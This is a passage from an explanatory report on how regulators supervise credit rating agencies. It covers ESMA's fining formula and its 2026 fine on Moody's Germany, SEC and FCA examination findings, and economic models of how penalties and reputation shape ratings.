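| Agency reported the breach quickly, effectively and completely | 0.4 | −60% |
| Agency voluntarily took measures to prevent a similar breach | 0.6 | −40% |

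ESMA does not multiply these numbers together. It applies each one separately to the basic amount and adds or subtracts the difference. If B is the basic amount, each a is an aggravating multiplier and each m is a mitigating one, then:

Fine = B × [1 + sum of (a − 1) − sum of (1 − m)]

If a breach with a basic amount of €100,000 lasted more than six months and revealed systemic weaknesses, ESMA would add €50,000 for the duration and €120,000 for the weaknesses, making the fine €270,000. Multiplying the basic amount by both coefficients (1.5 and 2.2) would give €330,000.

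The fine cannot exceed 20% of the agency's turnover in the previous year, but it must at least equal any financial benefit from the breach. If one act breaks two rules, only the higher fine applies.

The formula sets higher fines for small agencies relative to their turnover. For a serious breach, the basic amount for an agency with €5 million in turnover is about €500,000, which is 10% of its turnover. For an agency with €200 million, it is about €750,000, or less than 0.4%.

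### The Moody's Germany case

In 2026 ESMA fined Moody's Deutschland GmbH (Moody's Germany) €2,145,000 for sending it unreliable data. The company reported data to ESMA for itself and five other Moody's agencies in the EU. Its turnover in 2025 was between €185 million and €190 million.

Agencies must supply current ratings for the European Rating Platform, a public website that ESMA runs, and historical data for statistics on how ratings have performed. Moody's built an automated reporting system in 2015 and 2016 by adapting older tools. After each submission ESMA's system returned a file listing any errors, but the Moody's team in charge stopped processing these files for two years without any control function noticing. ESMA's *Decision of the Board of Supervisors* (2026) describes what went wrong:

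- In April 2019 Moody's discovered that 6,639 ratings and 87,483 rating actions, such as upgrades and downgrades, were missing from the platform.
- In 2019 ESMA found 302 ratings that Moody's had wrongly marked as irrelevant to the performance statistics. Moody's then found another 2,400.
- In 2022 ESMA found that Moody's had classified 2,558 ratings of financial institutions as ratings of ordinary companies.
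- Sixteen ratings linked to Russian entities still appeared as active after Moody's should have withdrawn them under EU sanctions.

Moody's was slow to tell ESMA about the errors it found. It waited until November 2019 to report the missing ratings it had discovered in April, and then said only that "a number" were affected. When ESMA asked about the 302 wrongly marked ratings, Moody's compliance, technology and legal staff discussed how to answer, and the company replied about those alone. ESMA learned of the other 2,400 in March 2024. In June 2024, 80 of the original 302 were still wrong in ESMA's system.

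ESMA's supervisors referred the case on 16 December 2024, and ESMA appointed an investigating officer the same day. She sent Moody's her initial findings in November 2025 and gave the Board her final findings on 26 February 2026. The Board agreed with all of them in April, and Moody's accepted the Board's provisional findings in May. The Board adopted its decision on 30 June, and ESMA (2026) announced the fine on 2 July.

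ESMA concluded that Moody's had been negligent, because a careful agency would have foreseen the breaches, but it found no evidence that Moody's had acted deliberately. Moody's had blamed its failure to fix the errors found in 2019 partly on "resource constraints" and preparations for Brexit. ESMA did not accept this as an excuse. Moody's internal auditors had warned in 2019 that the company had no process for resolving errors, and in 2022 they rated its reporting "Unsatisfactory".

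The Board found four breaches and calculated a fine for each:

| Breach | Basic amount | Repetition | Duration | Systemic weakness | Voluntary remedy | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rating data | €75,000 | +€90,000 | +€37,500 | +€90,000 | – | €292,500 |
| Historical performance data | €75,000 | – | +€37,500 | +€90,000 | – | €202,500 |
| Policies and procedures | €750,000 | – | +€375,000 | – | −€300,000 | €825,000 |
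| Internal controls | €750,000 | – | +€375,000 | – | −€300,000 | €825,000 |

Applying the formula took judgment, because ESMA had to decide what counted as a repetition. It grouped the errors in the current data into 13 types and treated the first as the original breach and the other 12 as repetitions, each adding €7,500. Moody's had suggested counting four types, which would have reduced the fine by €67,500. In a 2023 case against S&P, ESMA had counted each misreported rating separately. On that basis, the 6,639 missing ratings alone would have added almost €50 million, enough to reach the cap of 20% of turnover. ESMA said it could not count that way here because it did not know the full number of errors. This was a good practical reason, but it had the odd result that Moody's avoided a larger fine because its records were too poor.

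ESMA reduced Moody's fines for the policy and control breaches because Moody's had replaced its reporting system, a project it finished in September 2025. ESMA refused this reduction for the two data breaches because Moody's had discovered new reporting errors in August and September 2025. The refusal cost Moody's only €60,000. ESMA increased the two data fines for systemic weakness but not the other two, presumably because those fines were already for weak procedures and controls.

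Moody's argued that the two breaches involving data arose from the same acts, and that the failures in procedures and controls did too. It said only the higher fine in each pair should apply, which would have reduced the total to €1,117,500. ESMA replied that the two sets of data fell under separate legal duties, and that failing to write an adequate procedure is different from failing to check that staff carried it out.

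Moody's would have paid €990,000 less if it had qualified for the reduction for reporting all four breaches quickly and completely, which is more than any of these disputes cost it. The EU thus rewards candour with a lower fine, whereas the SEC relies partly on anonymity. It is doubtful that the reduction matters much to a company of this size, since the entire fine was a little over 1% of its annual turnover.

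The errors affected only the data that Moody's sent to ESMA, and the ratings on Moody's own website were correct. The errors still mattered because wrongly marked ratings drop out of the statistics that investors and researchers use to judge an agency's accuracy. SEC staff took a milder view of a similar problem in 2024, when they did not class a large agency's incomplete rating history as a material regulatory deficiency.

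The case contains no evidence that a client influenced a rating, but ESMA imposed the two largest fines under Article 6, titled "Independence and avoidance of conflicts of interest". The article refers to an annex that also contains general rules on procedures and controls, and ESMA reads those rules as covering all of an agency's duties. A fine under Article 6 is therefore not proof of a conflict of interest.

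### The Court of Auditors' review

The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU institutions, examined whether ESMA's supervision was effective. Its staff read samples of registration and supervision files, interviewed ESMA staff, visited three rating agencies and questioned ten national regulators. Outside experts reviewed the public disclosures of five agencies. The auditors concluded that ESMA had laid "good foundations" in a short time but was not yet fully effective.

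The most important gap concerned independence, because ESMA had not yet examined certain types of conflict of interest. The European Court of Auditors recommended that ESMA review in a structured way how agencies manage conflicts, particularly over analysts' trading and financial transactions, and test whether the information agencies gave it was accurate. The SEC's fixed list of areas to review guards against this kind of gap, although its examiners can also miss things within an area.

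The auditors also found it hard to follow ESMA's reasoning. Supervisors and risk analysts agreed changes to an agency's risk scores in informal meetings and kept no record of why. ESMA had not explained why it did limited work in some high-risk areas. It had no dedicated computer system for handling supervisory information, and the auditors could not always trace what checks its staff had made or how they reached their conclusions. These gaps do not prove that the supervisors made bad decisions, but they made it hard for ESMA to justify those decisions.

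The auditors praised ESMA's public database of rating performance, which had no equivalent elsewhere. But they doubted that its summary statistics were adequate or that ESMA checked the underlying data well enough.

ESMA (2016) welcomed the audit and said it would help improve supervision. ESMA has since shown signs of progress in checking data. By 2019 its supervisors were finding errors in Moody's performance data themselves, and in 2022 they found problems in many other fields. But they did not discover the 2,400 additional ratings that Moody's had kept quiet about, so the advice to test what agencies report was still relevant years later.

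ESMA has also acted on some conflicts of interest since the audit, issuing fines in 2019 and 2021 in cases about large shareholders in Fitch and Moody's. Its published case summaries include no breach involving analysts' trading, which the auditors had singled out. ESMA may have examined such trading and found nothing serious enough to fine, or it may have dealt with problems privately. The audit may not have caused the changes that followed, since EU law had already required agencies to send ESMA more detailed data from June 2015.

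### Extending the model to ESG ratings

The EU is now applying much of this system to providers of ESG ratings, which assess how companies handle environmental, social and governance matters. The European Commission published detailed rules on fees and on penalties on 30 July 2026, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons (2026). The fee rules took effect the next day and the penalty rules on 19 August.

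The procedure closely follows the one for rating agencies. An investigating officer sends the provider a statement of findings and considers its reply before the case goes to the Board of Supervisors. If the Board agrees with the findings, the provider can comment again before the decision. ESMA has five years to impose a fine.

Providers will also pay the full cost of their supervision. EU providers pay €40,000 for authorisation, or €20,000 for certain small ones. Annual fees generally depend on turnover from ESG ratings. Under a temporary regime, annual fees for small registered providers cannot exceed 2% of that turnover, and the smallest pay none.

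ESG ratings will be harder to check against results than credit ratings. A credit rating predicts default, which can be observed, so ESMA can ask an agency to back-test its ratings. Many ESG ratings do not predict a single observable event, so a supervisor can examine little besides the provider's procedures and conflicts of interest.

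## What economic theory predicts inspection will do

Examinations and fines give a rating agency more to lose if it gets a rating wrong or is caught distorting one. Jones and colleagues, who studied ratings of European banks, set out three ways an agency might respond.

Under the disciplining hypothesis, agencies check information more carefully, improve their methodologies and monitor how their ratings perform, so ratings become more accurate. Under the conservatism hypothesis, agencies give lower ratings because a rating that was too generous attracts more criticism than one that was too harsh. Under the reputation hypothesis, agencies give lower ratings after a scandal to win back trust, especially where they have few competitors, since a good reputation earns them more in future there. Some economists add that an agency may rebuild trust in order to exploit it later by inflating ratings,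 in which case the improvement would be temporary.

| Hypothesis | Rating levels | False warnings | Market reaction to upgrades | Market reaction to downgrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disciplining | Fall | No change | Stronger | Stronger |
| Conservatism | Fall | Rise | Possibly stronger | Weaker |
| Reputation | Fall, most where reputation matters most | Rise, most where reputation matters most | Possibly stronger, depending on reputation | Weaker, depending on reputation |

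The market reactions show how much investors learn from a rating change. If investors think an agency is downgrading borrowers to protect itself, a downgrade tells them little about the borrower and prices barely move. The agency will probably check upgrades with extra care, so prices may respond more to them.

All three hypotheses predict lower ratings, so lower ratings alone cannot show which one is right. False warnings are also weaker evidence than the table suggests. Suppose an agency rated 100 companies BBB- to keep their business, although each had a 3% chance of defaulting within a year and should have been rated BB+. If the agency stopped inflating the ratings, it would downgrade all 100. About 97 would not default that year, so their downgrades would count as false warnings even though the agency had become more honest. Controlling for the companies' finances would not solve the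 problem, because the change was in the agency's standard.

Conservatism and reputation are also hard to separate. Dimitrov and colleagues, who studied the effects of the Dodd-Frank Act, treat fear of legal penalties as part of the reputation hypothesis. They argue that a penalty costs an agency more in lost future profit where it has few competitors. If so, fear of fines would also lower ratings most in those markets, the pattern Jones and colleagues use to identify reputation. Dimitrov and colleagues favored reputation as the explanation for US companies' ratings, while Jones and colleagues favored conservatism for European banks. In *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, deHaan (2016) found evidence closer to the disciplining hypothesis.

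The disciplining hypothesis also assumes that more careful work produces better ratings. Cohn, Rajan and Strobl (2013), in *Credit Ratings: Strategic Issuer Disclosure and Optimal Screening*, built a model in which this can fail because issuers manipulate the information they give the agency. When the agency screens more intensely, passing becomes more valuable, so issuers may manipulate more. The agency may then be better off not screening at all, even if screening costs it nothing extra. An examiner who read only the agency's file might not notice the manipulation, since the analysts would have followed their methodology with bad data.

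### One-sided penalties

A simple calculation shows why an agency might deliberately rate too low. Suppose it can give only a high or a low rating. A high rating on a borrower that defaults costs the agency H, and a low rating on a borrower that survives costs it L. If the chance of default is p, the expected cost of a high rating is p × H and the expected cost of a low one is (1 − p) × L. The agency saves money by giving the low rating when:

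p > L / (L + H)

With equal costs, the threshold is 50%. If H is four times L, it is 20%.

Suppose a rating that proves too high costs the agency H, one that proves too low costs it L, and the agency rates 100 borrowers that each have a 30% chance of default. If H equals L, it gives them all the high rating, and about 30 of those ratings prove too high. If H is four times L, it gives them all the low rating, and about 70 prove too low. The agency then makes more than twice as many mistakes, but they cost it 70L, whereas the 30 mistakes from high ratings would have cost 120L. It estimates the risk at 30% in both cases, so the lower ratings don't reflect better analysis or more honesty.

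Real agencies use about 20 grades, and the boundary between investment grade and junk is at a much lower default risk than 20%. But the same reasoning applies at each boundary: raising H relative to L moves borderline borrowers into the lower grade.

A one-sided penalty can still help if the agency was already biased in the other direction. Under the issuer-pays model, L includes the fees that an agency loses when a client leaves over a low rating. If L is four times H, the threshold is 80%, and the agency will give the high rating to some borrowers that are more likely than not to default. Raising H fourfold lowers the threshold to 50%, and raising H fourfold again lowers the threshold to 20%. To set the right penalty, a regulator would need to know the strength of the commercial pressure, which probably differs between markets. A bank that arranges many mortgage securities can threaten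 to withdraw more business than a company that borrows every few years. A penalty that is too weak for structured finance may therefore be too strong for ordinary corporate bonds.

Even 50% may not be the right target. An investor usually loses more by buying a highly rated bond that defaults than by passing up a sound one, so investors may prefer a cautious agency. Caution does less harm if the agency applies it consistently and investors know about it.

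The economists Goel and Thakor argued in 2011 that the penalties on agencies are one-sided, and Dimitrov and colleagues used their argument to explain how Dodd-Frank could make ratings worse. If an issuer with an investment-grade rating defaults, investors may sue and the SEC may investigate. Nobody is likely to challenge a junk rating on an issuer that stays solvent. Dodd-Frank increased the first risk by making it easier for investors to sue. They previously had to show that an agency knew its rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy, but now they need to show only that it knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation of the security.

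The argument assumes that penalties depend on how a rating turns out, which fits lawsuits better than inspection. SEC examiners check whether analysts followed the methodology, and an analyst who departs from it to lower a rating breaks the same rule as one who departs from it to raise a rating. ESMA's formula for fines also treats ratings that are too high and too low the same way. Jones and colleagues note that the EU's 2013 amendments let issuers as well as investors sue for damages, so even civil liability there is less one-sided on paper. But these rules balance the penalties only if someone also uses them against harsh ratings. If examiners mostly choose files where they suspect inflated ratings, agencies will still face one-sided penalties.

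How much the agency wants to please its clients also matters. In a later model by Goel and Thakor, *Information reliability and welfare*, an agency weighs the conflicting goals of issuers and investors. It wants to inflate ratings a little, but would rather give an unbiased rating than inflate one beyond a certain limit. This could explain why agencies use a few broad grades. On a very fine scale an agency could always exaggerate slightly, but with broad grades even the smallest exaggeration may be larger than it is willing to make.

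Well-designed legal penalties need not cause excessive caution. Pacces and Romano (2014) propose making agencies liable for wrong ratings without proof of fault, but with a cap on damages and a correction for systemic crises. Agencies could choose how much liability to accept for their predictions, and could opt out entirely unless regulators relied on the rating. In the calculation above, the cap would stop H from becoming so large that the agency rated nearly everyone low, but the regulator would still have to work out how large H should be.

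### Whether a penalty deters favours to clients

Suppose that an agency could keep a client worth $2 million in future profit by inflating a rating, that examiners have a 10% chance of catching it, and that the fine would be $5 million. The expected fine is 10% of $5 million, or $500,000, so the agency expects to gain $1.5 million by inflating the rating. To deter it, the regulator would have to raise the fine above $20 million or the chance of detection above 40%.

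The EU's minimum fine equals the agency's gain from the breach, so it deters a breach only if detection is certain. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine is a tenth of the gain. ESMA can impose larger fines. Its formula gives €4.05 million for one intentional breach by a large agency, with every aggravating multiplier applied except the one for repetition. At the same chance of detection, the expected fine would be €405,000, which is less than an important client could be worth.

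Besides fining an agency, the regulator may require it to replace systems or hire staff, which can cost more than the fine. Publicity may also drive away investors and issuers, although it has less effect in the United States because the SEC's reports don't name the agencies, as *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) points out.

The most an agency can lose is its registration. Before Dodd-Frank, the SEC could revoke it if the agency lacked adequate resources. The act also lets the SEC suspend or revoke an agency's registration for a particular class of securities if its ratings there prove inaccurate, according to Dimitrov and colleagues. Suppose an agency caught doing the favour above also faced a 5% risk of losing its registration for a year, and with it $300 million in profit. That adds an expected $15 million to the $5 million fine. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty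 rises to $2 million, enough to cancel the gain.

A small risk of losing registration can matter more to a rating agency than a substantial fine, but only if the agency believes the regulator would carry out the threat. Suspending Moody's, S&P or Fitch would disrupt the many investors whose rules require ratings. The threat is therefore less believable against them than against a small agency, even though inflated ratings from them would do the most damage.

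Examiners are likely to catch a missing document, but much less likely to catch a close call that a committee resolved in a client's favour. A rational agency will therefore improve its paperwork before it stops favouring clients, and examiners may find fewer breaches while clients keep their influence.

An agency does not weigh gains against losses as a single person would. A fine can arrive years after the breach, as it did for Moody's Germany, and a manager whose bonus depends on this year's revenue may not worry about it.

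### How concern for reputation can suppress information

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, shows how concern for reputation can make advice less honest, even when the adviser wants to tell the truth.

In the model, an adviser receives a signal, usually correct, about which of two equally likely states of the world is true. The adviser then sends a message to a decision maker, who acts on it and later learns the true state. A good adviser wants the same decision as the decision maker, while a bad adviser wants a higher action whatever the signal. The decision maker doesn't know which type the adviser is, but revises its estimate after each message and outcome. They then play a second round with a new question.

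Morris gives the example of an investor whose financial adviser may be trying to get rid of surplus stock. In the second and final round, the adviser has no future reputation to protect, so a good one tells the truth and a bad one always says "buy". The investor pays more attention to "buy" from an adviser with a good reputation. A good adviser therefore wants a good reputation in the first round, simply so that the investor will listen to useful advice in the second.

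The trouble is that bad advisers say "buy" more often than good ones. Suppose that half of advisers are good, that signals are right 75% of the time, and that a bad adviser always says "buy" while a good one tells the truth. By Morris's formulas, the probability that the adviser is good changes as follows:

| Advice and outcome | Probability that the adviser is good |
|---|---|
| Before any advice | 50% |
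| "Don't buy", whatever happens | 100% |
| "Buy", and the asset does well | 43% |
| "Buy", and the asset does badly | 20% |

The adviser loses reputation by saying "buy", even when the advice proves correct. A good adviser who sees a promising asset therefore has a reason to advise against it. If good advisers do this often, "don't buy" carries less information, so saying it falsely does less harm to the current decision and is even more tempting. Morris proves that if future decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the first round of advice conveys no information.

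Dimitrov and colleagues apply this to ratings by replacing "buy" with a high rating and the bad adviser with an agency that favours its clients. After a scandal, investors suspect every agency of inflation, so an honest one may lower its ratings to show that it does not inflate them. Investors who understand this will discount its downgrades, which explains the weaker market reaction in the table of predictions.

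In the model, reputation also makes bad advisers less biased, which Morris calls the discipline effect, and helps the decision maker learn which advisers are good, which he calls the sorting effect. Either benefit can outweigh the information lost when good advisers hold back. If the current decision matters enough, good advisers tell the truth and that loss disappears.

Several of Morris's assumptions fit rating agencies imperfectly. He assumes a bad adviser is biased in one known direction, which suits the issuer-pays model, but an investor may also suspect an agency of rating low to avoid fines. Morris finds that good advisers can tell the truth if bias is equally likely in either direction and there are only two messages. A rating scale has many grades, and with more than two messages he expects good advisers to cluster in the middle.

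The model also assumes that messages are costless, whereas an agency may lose a client by giving a low rating. Morris notes that costly signals can lead to very different results because they may let a good adviser distinguish itself from a bad one. An honest agency might therefore prove its independence by giving ratings that visibly lose it business. Morris's decision maker also does not commit in advance to a rule for using the advice, but bank regulators did when they tied capital requirements to ratings. An investor can discount a needlessly low rating, but a bank subject to such a rule must still hold the extra capital.

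An agency may also worry about looking incompetent instead of biased. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, model an expert who recommends either a risky option or a safe one. Only the risky option reveals whether the expert was right, so safe advice leaves the expert's reputation untouched. The expert recommends the risky option only if its chance of success is at least:

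loss from failure / (gain from success + bonus for success + loss from failure)

If a failure hurts the expert four times as much as a success helps, and there is no bonus, the required chance of success is 80%, which is equivalent to the 20% default threshold. A bonus worth three times the ordinary gain would lower it to 50%. Experts with better reputations demand stronger evidence if the harm from failure, relative to the gain from success, grows with reputation. The model fits ratings only loosely, since investors can see whether a low-rated borrower survives, but it suggests that rewarding correct high ratings could offset a one-sided penalty.

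Inspection could also reduce the loss of information in Morris's model, which depends on advisers being unable to prove what signal they received. Morris points out that if they could prove it afterwards, concern for reputation could make them tell the truth. A rating file provides part of that proof because it contains the rating model's output and the committee's reasons for departing from it. An examiner could use the file to tell an honest low rating from a defensive one, but would have to look for ratings that were too low as well as too high. The committee's judgement on a close case would still be hard to verify.

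## What examiners have found, 2008 to 2026

Since 2008, SEC examiners have kept finding the same kinds of fault at rating agencies. Analysts depart from the published methodology, files lack records they should contain, and people with a commercial interest get close to rating decisions. Agencies usually respond when examiners point out a problem, and they have many more written procedures than in 2008, but the SEC does not publish enough to show whether these faults have become rarer.

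### From missing procedures to broken ones

The SEC's first examination covered Fitch, Moody's and S&P's ratings of subprime mortgage securities and CDOs since January 2004, according to the law blog SEC Actions (*SEC Staff Report On Credit Rating Agencies*). None of the three agencies had specific, comprehensive written procedures for rating these securities, according to Investment Executive (*SEC finds shortcomings in credit rating agencies disclosure to investors*). The volume and complexity of the deals overwhelmed the agencies and led to errors and shortcuts, according to BIIA's summary of the findings (*SEC report on rating agencies role in subprime crisis*).

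Missing procedures also limit findings, because an examiner cannot show that an analyst broke a rule the agency never wrote down. As agencies wrote more procedures after 2008, examiners could identify more breaches, so a long list of findings in a later year may partly reflect an improvement in the agency's written procedures.

In 2011 the SEC published the results of its first examinations of all ten registered agencies and announced that its staff had concerns about each of them (SEC 2011). SEC Actions' *Key Findings of the Staff Report on Rating Agencies* reports that all ten had at times failed to follow their own rating procedures, and that two smaller agencies had notable lapses in how committees reviewed ratings. Two large agencies had no specific policy on rating companies that might own a significant stake in the agency. One smaller agency had weak barriers between its analysts and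 the staff of a side business.

Two years later, examiners found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their methodologies (Carrier Management, 2013). Four smaller agencies had failed to separate analysis from business, and nine agencies, including all three large ones, kept inadequate records of rating actions. The drop from ten agencies to six may not show progress, because the 2011 figure covered rating procedures in general and the 2013 figure covered only methodologies.

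Some of the problems of 2008 returned a decade later. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Credit Ratings Exam Report Details Compliance Snafus* (2018) reports that one large agency rated so many transactions that it had not reviewed the terms of every one, as it needed to do to apply its criteria properly. It also lacked some required documents. It obtained them from issuers, then withdrew a significant number of other ratings because it had too little information. A smaller agency forgot to publish a rating and discovered the omission four months later, when an investor asked.

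Other agencies have rated borrowers without the information they needed. In 2020 a smaller agency issued ratings without documents that its rating committee had requested. In the 2024 cycle a small agency kept ratings in place after three quarters without the financial information it needed to monitor them. Examiners can spot this fault without judging a methodology, and it is directly relevant to whether ratings are accurate.

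### Signs of commercial pressure

In 2020 the staff checked, among other things, whether agencies kept sales and marketing apart from analysis. The findings in the SEC's *2020 Summary Report on Commission Staff's Examinations* (2020) include several that come close to the central conflict in the issuer-pays model. All of them concern "smaller" agencies, which that year meant any agency except Fitch, Moody's and S&P:

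- One person helped determine ratings, helped develop and approve methodologies, and apparently took part in sales.
- Analysts at one agency saw information about fees in several instances.
- Analysts at one agency regularly told clients what rating they would recommend before the committee had met.
- One agency raised a client's rating after the client complained in writing about the original one.

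The agency that raised the rating used a tool for the first time. The tool did not appear in its methodologies, its board had not approved it, and its staff had not validated it. The client's complaint may have been fair, and the higher rating may have been right. But the agency had no documents explaining the tool's analytical basis, so an examiner could not rule out the simpler explanation that the agency raised the rating to please the client.

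Another smaller agency disguised how much it depended on one client by splitting the client's bill between two fiscal years. SEC rules bar an agency from issuing ratings requested by a client that provided more than 10% of its net revenue in the previous fiscal year, and the agency split the bill to keep the client's share below that limit. If an agency with $20 million in revenue earned $2.4 million from one client, the client's share would be 12%. Moving $600,000 of that into the next year would reduce the reported share to 9.3% ($1.8 million of $19.4 million).

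Another SEC annual report described an agency that delayed downgrading several structured finance deals so that the issuers could restructure them and avoid the downgrade, according to GlobalCapital's *SEC Cites Compliance Concerns At Credit Raters*. This is one of the clearest favours to issuers in the examination findings. The restructuring may have made the deals safer, but until then investors were relying on ratings that the agency had reason to cut.

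Public accounts often omit the reason for a delay. For example, the SEC (2012) announced that one or more agencies had failed to downgrade certain securities on time, as their policies for ratings on watch required. A reader cannot tell from this whether the analysts were overworked, careless or helping a client.

The table below gives examples of recurring faults. The examples for 2020 and later come from the SEC's own reports, and most of the earlier ones come from press summaries. The table omits the SEC's April 2026 report on the 2025 cycle.

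| Fault | 2008 to 2013 | 2018 to 2020 | 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities ownership | Two large agencies had no specific policy on rating their own major shareholders | A smaller agency had missing or inconsistent records of personal financial accounts | Analysts at a large and a medium agency helped rate issuers whose securities they owned |
| Sales or business influence | Four smaller agencies did not separate business from analysis | One person at a smaller agency worked on ratings, methodologies and apparently sales | A senior employee with a sales role at a small agency pressed for rating actions, which the agency disputes |
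| Departures from methodology | All ten agencies broke their rating procedures at times | A large agency applied the wrong criteria to certain ratings for several years | A medium agency left out relevant methodologies for about five years |
| Weak controls | Three smaller agencies had weak supervisory controls | Second reviewers at a large agency missed errors in model inputs | A medium agency misclassified securities and skipped required analyses |
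| Missing records | Nine agencies kept inadequate records | A large agency lacked required documents | Two agencies did not record why a rating differed materially from the model's result |
| Late surveillance | One or more agencies downgraded securities late | A large agency was slow to reinstate ratings it had ended by mistake | A small agency missed deadlines for annual reviews |

Many of these faults may not have helped clients. In 2020, when the large agency corrected the ratings to which it had applied the wrong criteria, it downgraded one and upgraded some others. Most of the corrected errors had therefore made borrowers look riskier than the agency's own criteria implied. Paying clients want the opposite, so carelessness explains these errors better than commercial pressure does.

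### The 2024 examinations

The SEC staff listed 25 numbered findings at eight of the ten agencies in the 2024 cycle, and also found that one agency appeared not to comply with parts of an SEC order. The three large agencies had seven of the numbered findings, two medium ones had eight and three small ones had ten. A single small agency had six. Sorted by their main subject, the 25 findings fall into eight groups:

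| Subject | Findings |
|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest, including securities ownership | 5 |
| Public disclosures and notices of errors | 4 |
| Records and documentation | 4 |
| Protection of confidential information | 3 |
| Handling of complaints | 3 |
| Application of the methodology | 2 |
| Surveillance | 2 |
| Duties of the board | 2 |

Only the five findings about conflicts of interest directly concern independence, though some of the others may concern it indirectly. At one large agency, for example, an analyst sent an issuer a draft report that accidentally revealed a rating action the agency was considering, before the committee had met. An issuer that learns of a planned downgrade early has time to argue against it.

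Three of the 25 findings were material regulatory deficiencies, and the SEC published the agencies' replies.

The large agency whose analyst voted on an issuer while owning its securities had not enforced its policy on share ownership. Several of its analysts had kept securities that the policy required them to sell. The agency replied that it had itself reported the vote to the SEC, convened a new committee, and suspended and later dismissed the analyst. It reviewed the holdings and trades of analysts hired in 2022 and 2023, and of a sample of analysts who had changed teams in 2022. It also checked committee votes by staff whose holdings overlapped with their area of work, and found no other case. It has since introduced automated checks and hired more compliance staff.

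An analyst who owns a borrower's bonds or shares may gain from a high rating whether or not the borrower is an important client. This conflict would exist even at an agency that investors paid. One vote may not change a committee's decision. The SEC's summary does not include the new committee's decision, so readers cannot tell whether the analyst's vote affected the rating.

In the finding about methodology, a medium agency had failed to apply all the relevant methodologies to one entity. The error lasted about five years, during which several committees assessed the entity. A committee chair noticed it in 2023, and the agency reported it to the SEC. In its reply, the agency said that a senior analyst must now attest that the committee's materials are complete, and that committees must record which methodologies they used and why. It had also raised the minimum number of voters, ordered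 more training and disciplined some of those involved.

Several committees missed the same omission, which suggests that each relied on the previous one's work. Moody's had similarly reused the cushion from an earlier Citigroup deal. A committee protects against one analyst's mistake only if its members check what the analyst gives them. The SEC did not disclose whether the entity's rating had been too high or too low, and its summary gives no sign of client pressure.

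At a small agency, a senior employee who took part in sales and marketing talked to an analyst about the need for certain actions on many ratings. An unscheduled committee then met at short notice to act on them. SEC staff concluded that the employee had tried to influence the ratings and had therefore taken part in determining them, which the rules prohibit for anyone with a sales role.

The small agency denied that the employee had tried to influence the ratings, but accepted that such a conversation could at least appear improper. It brought in outside lawyers to investigate. Its independent directors then sent the employee a warning letter, ordered training for the employee and others, strengthened the agency's policies and added compliance staff.

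Of the three serious cases, this one is the most relevant to whether commercial interests influence ratings, but the SEC did not disclose whether the employee wanted upgrades or downgrades, what the committee decided, or whether the borrowers were paying clients. A salesperson could have had a legitimate reason to point out that ratings were out of date. Even so, the rule makes sense, because an analyst may find it hard to ignore a senior colleague who brings in revenue.

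The large agency dismissed an analyst, while the small agency gave a senior employee a warning and training. The small agency disputed the allegation, and the facts may justify its lighter response. But an agency may also be more reluctant to dismiss someone who brings in business.

### Whether the remedies worked

SEC staff have accepted most of the remedies agencies have proposed. In 2012 they judged that all but one agency had appropriately addressed the previous year's recommendations. In 2020 they accepted the response to every recommendation from 2019. In the 2024 cycle they accepted most responses, but one recommendation from 2022 and several from 2023 remained open.

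Acceptance of a remedy does not necessarily mean that it has fixed the problem. The staff acknowledged in 2020 that agencies may not have fully carried out a remedy by the next examination, and that examiners may not yet be able to judge whether it works. An agency can adopt a new policy in a few months, but it may take years to show that analysts follow it.

In 2023 SEC staff found that a medium-sized agency did not monitor certain types of account in which employees could hold securities. The agency introduced new procedures in early 2024 and reviewed old account statements, as the SEC had recommended. Through the review, it found that one analyst had taken part in several rating committees while owning the issuer's securities. Some of those committees had met after the new procedures began, so the procedures had not prevented the conflict.

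In their account of earlier recommendations, the staff described a second case of an analyst rating an issuer while owning its securities. The case is not among the 25 numbered findings for 2024, so anyone who counted only those new findings would miss it.

Another open recommendation concerned a small agency whose performance measures rewarded analysts for speed without regard to quality. SEC staff thought the system also served sales goals and exposed analysts to commercial considerations. The agency abolished it, and its board promised to be more active in deciding what resources the agency needed. In 2024 the staff saw the board paying more attention, but still found apparent weaknesses that could affect the integrity of ratings. Abolishing a bad incentive may not be enough if the agency has too few analysts, because they will still have to hurry.

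The staff were also still checking whether a large agency had fixed its incomplete rating histories, and whether another agency had done enough to comply with an SEC order. In the 2024 cycle they again found incomplete histories at a large agency and apparent non-compliance with an order. The SEC does not name the agencies, so readers cannot tell whether the same ones failed twice.

The clearest failure is that a small agency still had not met a 2022 recommendation to improve its controls over the quality of its data, the vetting of new transactions and the information it gathered about issuers, all of which are basic to credit rating.

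### The SEC's claims of progress

From the start, SEC officials have described the agencies as improving. In a July 2008 speech, the SEC's chairman said the problems were "being dealt with in real time", since each agency had agreed to remedial measures. In 2012 Thomas Butler, then director of OCR, said oversight was "having a positive effect". He later said it "is improving compliance", according to Private Banker International. According to *SEC Issues Annual Report on Credit Rating Agencies* (Lange, 2015), the reports published that year credited agencies with better controls, accountability and governance.

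The SEC gave the most detail in 2020. Its staff had found that agency employees understood the rules better and that most agencies had improved their compliance monitoring and internal audits. Some agencies had also begun to report possible breaches without waiting for examiners to find them.

Part of this is credible. In 2008 the three largest agencies lacked comprehensive written procedures for some of their most important products. By 2024 examiners could fault an agency because its board had approved a methodology but not a quantitative tool used with it. Examiners also see far more than they publish, so their general impression deserves some weight.

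But the SEC is assessing the effects of its own work, and most of the improvements it describes are in policies, staffing and awareness. These changes make breaches less likely, but they do not show that breaches have fallen. The 2020 report includes the staff's praise, but it also describes the agency that split a client's bill to avoid the 10% limit. Most agencies may have improved while one or two remained poor, but the SEC's general statements do not show how many agencies are in each group.

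The record fits the prediction that agencies will improve their paperwork before they stop favouring clients. It also fits a more generous explanation, that better procedures have reduced favours to clients and the remaining cases are exceptions. Examination findings alone cannot show which is right, because examiners cannot detect a favour that leaves no trace in the file.

### What British supervisors saw in the committee room

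Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has recently published two reviews of agencies registered in the UK. For one of them, the *Credit Rating Agencies multi-firm review* (2025), FCA staff observed live and mock rating committee meetings, read the agencies' procedures, spoke to managers and examined errors that the agencies had reported.

Encouragingly, every agency in the review assigned new ratings by committee, and no single member could veto a decision. The FCA praised a practice in which members voted in reverse order of seniority, so that junior analysts were less likely to follow their managers.

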